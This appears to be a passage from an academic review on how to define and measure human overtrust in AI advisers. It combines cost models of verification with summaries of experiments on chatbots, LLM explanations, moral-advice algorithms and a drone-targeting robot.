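An observer can apply a process definition before anyone knows the right answer, or when there isn't one. For example, an observer can easily find out whether an editor read the short stories before accepting an AI system's ranking, even though nobody can prove which story deserves a prize.

This definition also distinguishes people whom the outcome definition treats alike. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, argue that results alone can't separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance. Two doctors may accept the same wrong diagnosis, one after comparing it with the patient's file and the other without opening the file. Shaw and Nave's term "cognitive surrender" also refers to minimal scrutiny, although they identified it by counting accepted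 errors.

### How much checking is enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised the main objection in a 2000 article on attention and complacency. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on aviation safety, quotes their complaint that calling behaviour complacent means "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". An operator can't watch several instruments at once, so even one who divides their attention in the best possible way will miss some failures. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency.

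Moray and Inagaki therefore argue that an operator is complacent only if they check the automation less often than is optimal. The optimal rate depends on how often the automation fails, how much harm a missed failure causes, and how much effort checking takes, including how much it interrupts other work.

A small example shows why this brings back the problem of the missing standard. Suppose checking a recommendation costs 1, an uncaught error costs 20, and a check catches every error. If the adviser's error rate is *e*, accepting a recommendation unchecked costs 20*e* on average. Checking is worthwhile if 20*e* is greater than 1, that is, if the error rate exceeds 5%. For 100 recommendations, the costs are:

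| Error rate | Never checking | Always checking | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 100 | Never check |
| 5% | 100 | 100 | No difference |
| 10% | 200 | 100 | Always check |

A person who never checks behaves the same way in all three rows, but checks too little only in the last. We can apply the process definition without knowing whether any particular recommendation is right, but we need to know at least whether the adviser's error rate is above or below 5%, and nobody knows this about a new adviser.

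Which answers a person checks can also matter more than how many they check. If the adviser is wrong on 1% of 80 science questions and 21% of 20 sport questions, its overall error rate is 5%, and both policies in the table cost 100. Checking only the sport questions costs 20, and the remaining science errors cost 16 on average, for a total of 36. Checking 20 questions at random would still cost 100 on average.

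*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* appears to contradict Moray and Inagaki. In its model of a flight simulation, the best way to monitor the automation was the same regardless of its reliability. The two may be compatible, because reliability changes the best policy only when it crosses a threshold. In the example above, a person should always check the advice at an error rate of either 10% or 40%. The model also lets researchers judge monitoring by its efficiency instead of by missed failures, and participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently.

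### Checking an adviser with an unknown error rate

When the error rate is unknown, checking also gives people information about the adviser. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to have an error rate of 2% or 20%. The expected error rate is 11%, so the person should check the first recommendation. Each check that finds no error makes the lower rate more likely. After eight such checks in a row, the expected error rate falls just below 5%, and the next recommendation is no longer worth checking just to catch an error in it.

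The person has good reason to accept the ninth recommendation without question, but an observer who started watching only then might call this overtrust. Nguyen thinks that an unquestioning attitude can result from earlier deliberation. To judge whether someone checks too little, an observer therefore needs to know what they checked before.

Sometimes a rough idea of the error rate is enough to show that someone checks too little. If an uncaught error causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 20, checking is worthwhile whenever the error rate exceeds 0.1%. Few people who have used a chatbot could reasonably assume that its error rate on difficult questions is that low. Someone who accepts its answers unchecked in such a case is checking too little, whether the chatbot is wrong 1% or 30% of the time.

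Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI system had made up. The courts treated this as a professional failure to verify. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, and a false one can seriously damage a case, so the criticism is sound even without an estimate of how often chatbots invent citations.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to everyone who fails to check. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The case was about the airline's liability rather than the customer's trust. Still, a customer has much less reason than a lawyer to think an official answer needs checking, and blaming the customer would have excused the airline. Moray and Inagaki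 similarly feared that talk of complacency puts the blame on operators.

### Who checks a chatbot's answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied how people behave when checking is easy. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

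Checking was mostly a personal habit. 82 participants visited a website other than an AI tool for all six questions, while 63 never did for any of them. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, but Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so what participants found while checking may have affected their trust.

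Yazan and colleagues describe high-trust participants who didn't check as overreliant, and some low-trust participants who always preferred web searches as underreliant. The first description is open to doubt because checking earned participants so little for their time. They received 10 pence for a right answer, and the study paid £12.50 an hour. Even someone who knew that the chatbot was wrong half of the time would have gained only 5 pence on average from a perfect check, which is what the study paid for about 14 seconds. A participant who cared only about money had good reason not to check. Most people probably also want to get answers right for their own satisfaction, but the experiment doesn't show how much that mattered to them, or whether the 63 would also skip checking a question about their health.

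There was also little evidence that checking improved accuracy. The number of non-AI websites that participants visited did not predict whether their answers were right. Participants who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted those tools more than usual. The difference may therefore reflect the participants themselves rather than an effect of checking.

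One reason is that Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which online sources conflict. For example, they asked which non-primate animals first showed that they recognise themselves in a mirror. Researchers demonstrated this in bottlenose dolphins in 2001 and in Asian elephants in 2006, but the elephant study became more famous, and several sources wrongly call it the first. A participant who doubted the chatbot's answer of "Asian elephants" could look it up and find sources that confirmed it.

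Measuring only how often participants checked would also have missed an effect of the chatbot's friendliness. For about half of the participants, the chatbot used emojis and friendly phrases. This roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.03), with no detectable change in how often they checked. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large but not statistically significant, so friendliness may make people agree more whether the answer is right or wrong.

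### Behaviour that goes with accepting errors

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of overreliance in how people use a chatbot, rather than only in whether they consult other sources. They asked 77 participants to complete three tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4, and recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. As in a reliance drill, they planted errors in the chatbot's answers and instructed it to defend them:

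- In the first task, participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking.
- In the second, they summarised a 700-word scientific article. The chatbot's summary contained 11 errors.
- In the third, they planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's suggestions included 20 errors, such as wrong ticket prices.

For the article and the trip, Liu and colleagues measured overreliance by the share of planted errors that remained in a participant's final answer. For the ranking task, they compared each participant's scores with and without the chatbot. They then used a computer program to group similar 10- to 60-second stretches of behaviour and looked for groups with unusually high or low overreliance scores.

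In trip planning, highly overreliant participants typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing. Participants with low scores did so one to three times and sometimes corrected the text afterwards. In the ranking task, highly overreliant participants returned to the chatbot for each item, whereas others read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves. Participants who read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot tended to accept fewer errors in the article and trip tasks.

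These patterns are plausible signs of too little scrutiny, but Liu and colleagues could find them only because they knew which answers were wrong. Anyone who uses these signs where the right answer is unknown must assume that they mean the same thing there. That is uncertain even across the three tasks, since frequent copying stood out only in trip planning. Each task had a 15-minute limit, so people may also have copied to save time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they have too little data to predict who will overrely.

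In the ranking task, nine participants with high overreliance scores paused for a long time, then typed and revised follow-up questions to the chatbot. One of them asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" The chatbot defended its ranking, as its instructions required, and participants tended to accept it. One overreliant participant said they had explained their disagreement to the chatbot and "it convinced me". These participants did question the advice, but they checked it with the same chatbot that had made the mistake.

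### Checks that find nothing

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish reliance from skepticism and verification, which may come before it and are easy to conflate in a process definition. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is comparing the answer with another source, which a person can attempt without succeeding. All 18 studies in their overview examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. In the others, researchers who saw people rely less on wrong answers could only infer that those people had become more skeptical or checked more.

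The difference between attempting and succeeding also changes how much checking is worthwhile. Let *d* be the share of errors that a person's check catches. In the earlier example, checking then pays only if 20*ed* is greater than 1:

| Share of errors that a check catches | Error rate above which checking pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 25% | 20% |

A person who would catch none of the errors in an adviser's advice should not check it, however bad the adviser is. For example, a patient who can't read an X-ray gains nothing by looking at it before accepting an AI system's diagnosis. The patient may still be wrong to accept the diagnosis, but in that case should ask a radiologist or decide without the system.

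In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately put people in a similar position. Participants who had finished high school judged whether AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

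Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the AI's answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, and arguments both for and against the answer.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
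|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Half of all the answers were wrong, so someone who accepted answers at random would have a false trust rate of about 50%.

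Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points. Reasoning traces left it almost unchanged, but led people to accept many more right answers. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. Both false trust and acceptance of wrong answers were lowest in the group that saw arguments on both sides. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the gap between 58.0% and 46.9% could be due to chance.

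Participants' opinions of the explanations were also a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. 83% of the time, they rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. This was more often than for any other kind of explanation, yet participants also accepted wrong answers most often when they saw the one-sided argument. Someone who reads such an argument attentively and finds it convincing may feel that they have checked the answer, and an observer would probably agree.

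Prior knowledge made a large difference. Among participants who saw only the answer, judgements were right 80.0% of the time when they had said beforehand that they knew the solution, and 46.7% of the time when they had said they couldn't solve the problem. Both groups might have studied the answer for equally long, but only the first had something to compare it with.

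## Overtrust as insensitivity to evidence about the adviser

People who can't check an answer may still learn something about the adviser that gave it, such as how often it has been wrong. Under the sensitivity criterion, we judge their trust by how it changes in response to this evidence, not by how high it is. If an investor learns that an adviser is much worse than they thought but follows it just as readily, their reliance isn't tracking its trustworthiness, whatever the right amount of trust may be.

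### What the argument needs

The argument has three premises:

1. The person has learned something that makes the adviser less likely to be right.
2. Someone who learns this should rely on the adviser less.
3. The person relies on it as much as before.

The person must understand and believe the news, and it must be relevant to the question at hand. An investor has good reason to trust the adviser less after learning that it was wrong about half of the last 100 recipients, but hardly any after learning that it makes spelling mistakes.

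Even relevant news doesn't always justify a different decision. Suppose a recipient is equally likely to return half or keep everything, the adviser says "invest", and the investor learns that the adviser is right 75% of the time instead of 90%. Given the advice, the chance of a return falls from 90% to 75%, which is still above the two thirds needed to justify investing, so the investor should follow the advice either way. Researchers therefore need news bad enough to justify a different decision, or a measure that registers smaller changes, such as the investor's estimate of the chance of a return.

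Reliance that doesn't change after bad news about an adviser also isn't always overreliance. Suppose an investor believes that an adviser is excellent but never follows it, and goes on ignoring it after learning that it is no better than a coin toss. The investor's mistake was to ignore the advice earlier, given what they believed then. To conclude from unchanged reliance that someone overtrusts an adviser after bad news, we also have to assume that they did not trust it too little before.

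### Algorithms modelled on impartial people and on criminals

*Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2022) tested whether people respond to this kind of news when they receive moral advice. In three online experiments, 1,593 people in the United States imagined choosing between a friend and a stranger. Some took the role of recruiters who had to hire one of the two and considered the stranger better qualified. Others took the role of prosecutors deciding whose firm to raid, or health officials deciding who would get the next place on a waiting list for a kidney.

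An adviser told participants that favouring the friend was either acceptable or unacceptable. They then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they would decide in favour of the stranger. Krügel and colleagues counted ratings below 50 as decisions for the friend. The last column of the table shows how many points closer to the friend the average rating was when the adviser called favouring the friend acceptable:

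| Adviser | Participants | Chose the friend when told it was unacceptable | Chose the friend when told it was acceptable | Influence of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial human | 310 | 23% | 43% | 16.0 |
| Algorithm modelled on impartial humans | 323 | 20% | 34% | 12.8 |
| Algorithm that works on an unknown basis | 309 | 21% | 32% | 11.0 |
| Algorithm modelled on convicted criminals | 321 | 15% | 36% | 17.5 |
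| Convicted criminal | 330 | 28% | 27% | 1.6 |

Participants ignored the human convict but not the algorithm that imitated convicts. Replacing an impartial human adviser with a convict reduced the influence of the advice by 14.4 points. Making the same change to the people the algorithm imitated increased its influence by 4.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the true change could be a fall of about 5 points, but not a fall as large as the one with human advisers.

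The algorithm with an unknown basis is a weaker test, because a lack of information about it isn't evidence against it. Participants knew the algorithm was designed to give this kind of advice, and Krügel and colleagues suggest that they may have assumed it was trustworthy because it was convenient to have help with an unpleasant choice.

The comparison between the two convict conditions is flawed because the researchers ran the algorithm condition first and the human condition afterwards, rather than assigning participants at random. Between 60% and 67% of participants with the human convict were men, compared with 35% to 46% of those with the algorithm. Adjusting for sex and other characteristics reduced the difference between the two advisers' influence only slightly, from 15.9 to 14.2 points, but the groups may have differed in unmeasured ways.

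The news also may not have met the conditions of the argument. The researchers excluded people who failed a comprehension question, about a fifth of those recruited, so the rest had probably read the description. But they may not have believed that anyone would build such an algorithm, or they may have thought that a criminal record matters less when the advice combines many people's judgements. If each convict judged correctly 60% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority judgement of 25 convicts would be right about 85% of the time. Participants did not know how many convicts the algorithm imitated, and people with similar backgrounds may well make similar mistakes. Still, someone could reasonably trust the algorithm more than a single convict.

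The criterion also assumes that convicts give worse moral advice. Krügel and colleagues cite research that found impaired moral judgement among some offenders, but they acknowledge that a criminal may know what is right and fail to do it. If convicts' advice is about as good as other people's, then the participants who followed the algorithm were not making a mistake, and those who ignored the human convict were showing prejudice, which is an error because they were responding to irrelevant information.

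About a quarter of participants said they would have judged differently without the advice, while more than half thought most others would have. Krügel and colleagues suggest that participants may be deceiving themselves. However, reversing the algorithm's advice changed the share who chose the friend by only 11 to 21 percentage points, so a quarter isn't obviously too low.

People's stated distrust of an AI system's morals also may not show how much the system influences them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, participants with a robot adviser often wrote that they did not trust its moral judgement.

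### A robot that disagrees at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied an adviser that deserved no trust. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with their first answer in half of the 12 rounds, regardless of who was right.

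In the first experiment, the 135 students analysed saw the robot either in the room or on a screen. In the second, the 423 people analysed took part online, with three virtual robots that varied in how human they seemed.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to kill or withdraw implied by their first answer | 61.9% | 66.7% |
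| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Change in confidence when the robot agreed and they kept their answer | +16.0 points | +16.1 points |
| Change in confidence when the robot disagreed and they kept their answer | −9.5 points | −8.4 points |

The robot's physical presence made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, people reversed their identifications after 65% to 69% of disagreements with each of the three robots.

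Relying on the robot made these participants less accurate, but the experiments don't show that they were insensitive to evidence about the robot, because they had very little. Nobody told them that the robot's answers were random or which of their own answers were right. The robot said that it could process such images but could also make mistakes. Every participant heard this, so the experiments can't show whether the warning about mistakes had any effect.

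Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants could have inferred from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty. But disagreement counts against an adviser only for people with reason to trust their own answers, and these participants were on average only about 55% confident in theirs. Suppose someone who is right 55% of the time thinks the robot is equally likely to be one that is right 90% of the time or one that is right 50% of the time. Six disagreements in 12 rounds should lower the chance that it is the better robot only from 50% to 49%.

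Participants' reliance depended on how they saw themselves and the robot. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had initially been 66% confident on average, compared with 49% for those who changed it. People who considered the robot more intelligent were also more likely to change their answer. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task as 3.8 out of 5 and their own as 2.9, so deferring to the robot was consistent with their beliefs. To test whether reliance was sensitive to evidence about the robot, the researchers could have told half of the participants beforehand that it would answer at random.

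### When people learn how accurate the adviser is

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison with a factual task in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. They used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Each of the 545 participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI system's guesses and could switch to them. Participants earned a $3 bonus if their final answer to one randomly chosen transcript was right.

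The researchers selected transcripts on which the AI was right one, two or three times out of five. They told roughly half of the participants how accurate the AI was.

| AI's accuracy | Did participants know it? | Right before the advice | Switched to the AI's guess | Right after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% |
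| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% |

The only statistically significant loss of accuracy occurred among participants who used the worst AI without knowing how bad it was. Participants who didn't know the AI's accuracy switched to its answer about equally often whether it was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, but they had no information about its quality to respond to. They typically expected it to be right about 60% of the time.

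That expectation explains why disclosure made little difference for the best AI. Participants learned that it was right 60% of the time, about what they had assumed. Bhattacharya and colleagues derive this from a simple model in which a person switches if they think the AI is more accurate than they are, so learning its accuracy changes the decision only if it changes which of the two they think is more accurate. An experimenter who saw only that reliance stayed the same might wrongly call these participants insensitive to the evidence.

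Participants who learned that the AI was right only 20% of the time reduced their reliance on it, but not enough. With three contestants to choose from, an adviser that is right 20% of the time is worse than a random guess, and each contestant it doesn't name has a 40% chance on average of being the right one. Someone who knows this should hardly ever abandon their own guess for the AI's, yet participants did so in 13.6% of all decisions. Switching barely affected their accuracy because their own guesses on these transcripts were also poor. The lack of measurable harm therefore doesn't show that they relied on the AI appropriately.

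These people received information that was much easier to use than what Krügel and colleagues' participants were given. An accuracy figure for the same five transcripts directly measures how good the advice is, whereas someone who learns that an algorithm imitates criminals has to work out what this implies for a hiring decision. The two studies are compatible if people respond to clear evidence about an AI system but fail to draw conclusions from its origins. This explanation is a guess, because the tasks also differed in other ways, including whether a right answer existed and earned money.

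### When reliance changes for other reasons

A change in reliance doesn't prove sensitivity either. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 455 people who each made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card, with advice from an AI. One group received advice every time. The other learned that the AI would give advice only when its input seemed beneficial, and then received none on two of the middle four decisions.

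The researchers measured how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice. The 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest switched 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes abstained and 38.2% if it had not. The other participants switched 68.1% and 73.4% of the time, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of abstention differed significantly between the self-rated experts and the rest (p = 0.016).

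The AI abstained at random and the quality of its advice was the same in both groups, so its abstentions were not real evidence that its advice deserved more trust. The self-rated experts' response may seem sensible because an adviser that gives advice only when it has something useful to offer does deserve more trust when it gives advice. But abstention did not noticeably raise the experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations (p = 0.49).

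Wolczynski and colleagues instead propose that continual advice tires people who trust their own judgement. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, while the others reported no difference. Before the first abstention, experts who always received advice and those whose AI would later abstain had accepted it about equally often when their own answer was wrong. Afterwards, acceptance fell to 41% in the first group but was 67% in the second. Abstention thus seems to have prevented a decline rather than created new trust. However, reported effort explains only about 2 of the roughly 15 percentage points by which experts' acceptance differed.

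People may follow more or less advice for reasons unrelated to the adviser, such as how tired they are. Researchers who want to attribute a change in reliance to evidence about an adviser therefore also have to measure what people believe about the adviser.

### Comparison with the counterintuitive-advice indicator

Neither the sensitivity criterion nor Schreck and colleagues' indicator requires knowing whether the advice is right, but they depend on different assumptions:

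| | Following counterintuitive advice | Insensitivity to evidence about the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | The person's own judgement is worth keeping, and they have no good reason to think the adviser's is better | The person understood and believed the news, which was relevant and bad enough to justify relying less |
| What it can detect | Giving up a strong judgement for an adviser of unknown quality | Reliance that stays the same when the adviser loses credibility |
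| What it misses | Overtrust in an adviser that confirms the person's judgement | Trust that falls after bad news but remains far too high |

An investor who thinks an adviser is right 99% of the time might lower that estimate only to 90% after learning that the adviser was right about just 55 of 100 recipients. The investor would still pass a test that checks only whether the estimate moved in the right direction. Counterintuitive advice might expose the overtrust, because the investor would probably follow advice to invest even in a recipient who had always kept everything.

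The experiment with convicts shows the opposite advantage of the sensitivity criterion. Krügel and colleagues had no group without advice, but participants ignored the human convict's advice, so the 27% to 28% of that group who chose the friend are a rough substitute. Compared with this group, the algorithm modelled on convicts raised the share to 36% when it called that choice acceptable and lowered it to 15% when it called it unacceptable. Most participants chose the stranger whatever the advice, so the majority yardstick would count only the increase of 8 or 9 percentage points as following counterintuitive advice. The sensitivity criterion also counts the decrease of 12 or 13 points, when the algorithm moved people towards the majority's choice.

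When each participant meets only one adviser, as in these experiments, researchers can use this criterion to tell that a group failed to respond to bad news about the adviser, but not which members would have relied less on an adviser they knew more about. Observing the same person before and after the news would solve this, although participants may then guess what the researchers want to see.

*Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that AI systems will often need to estimate and counteract people's tendency to overtrust them. Counting how often a user follows the advice wouldn't be enough to estimate that tendency. A system could also attach accurate warnings to its less reliable answers and record whether the user follows those answers less often.

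### An experiment that varies both

Researchers could combine the two criteria in one version of the investment game. Each player sees a recipient's last six decisions and then the advice to invest. The researchers vary the recipient's history, to make the advice more or less surprising, and what players know about the adviser. One group learns that the adviser was right about 90 of 100 earlier recipients, another that it was right about 50 of 100, and a third learns nothing. The adviser has to use information players don't have, such as a questionnaire the recipients filled in, so that players can reasonably combine its advice with the history.

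Suppose, as before, that players initially consider every rate of return equally likely, and that the adviser is equally reliable for both answers. The chance that the recipient returns half is then:

| Recipient's last six decisions | Before the advice | After "invest" from an adviser with 90 in 100 right | After "invest" from an adviser with 50 in 100 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned half three times | 50% | 90% | 50% |
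| Returned half once | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Never returned half | 12.5% | 56% | 12.5% |

A risk-neutral investor should follow the better adviser in the first two rows and keep the money in every other case. Players' mistakes would show which evidence they neglect. If they follow the better adviser in all three rows but never the worse one, they respond to the adviser's record but give the recipient's history too little weight. If they follow both advisers equally often, and mainly when the recipient has returned half three times, they respond to the recipient's history but not to the adviser's record.

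The clearest evidence of overtrust would come from players who follow the worse adviser's advice to invest in a recipient who has never returned half. Because they know this adviser's record, a high opinion of AI systems in general can't justify their decision. Another group, given no advice, would show how many players invest in such recipients anyway, perhaps out of generosity.

The players who know nothing about the adviser would show how much they trust it by default. Suppose that when the recipient has returned half once, 60 of 100 players follow the better adviser, 20 follow the worse one and 55 follow the unknown one. Players would then be treating an unknown AI system almost as if it had an excellent record. This wouldn't prove them wrong, but researchers could express their trust as a level of reliability and ask them to justify assuming it.

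The researchers should ask players to repeat the adviser's record, to check that they understood it, and should also ask whether they believe it. They should ask only some players to predict the adviser's accuracy before deciding, because Bhattacharya and colleagues found that asking first changed how often people switched. They could also randomly label the adviser as an AI system or an expert within each group, as Schreck and colleagues did with their single recommendation. This would test whether people discount bad news about an AI system more than the same news about a human, and would avoid the flaw of running one condition after the other.

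On moral questions, researchers have no record of right answers to show participants. They could still vary how surprising the advice is by using some dilemmas on which people without advice nearly all agree and others on which they are divided. To vary the adviser's credibility, researchers would have to describe where its judgements come from, as Krügel and colleagues did, and defend the assumption that one source is worse than another.
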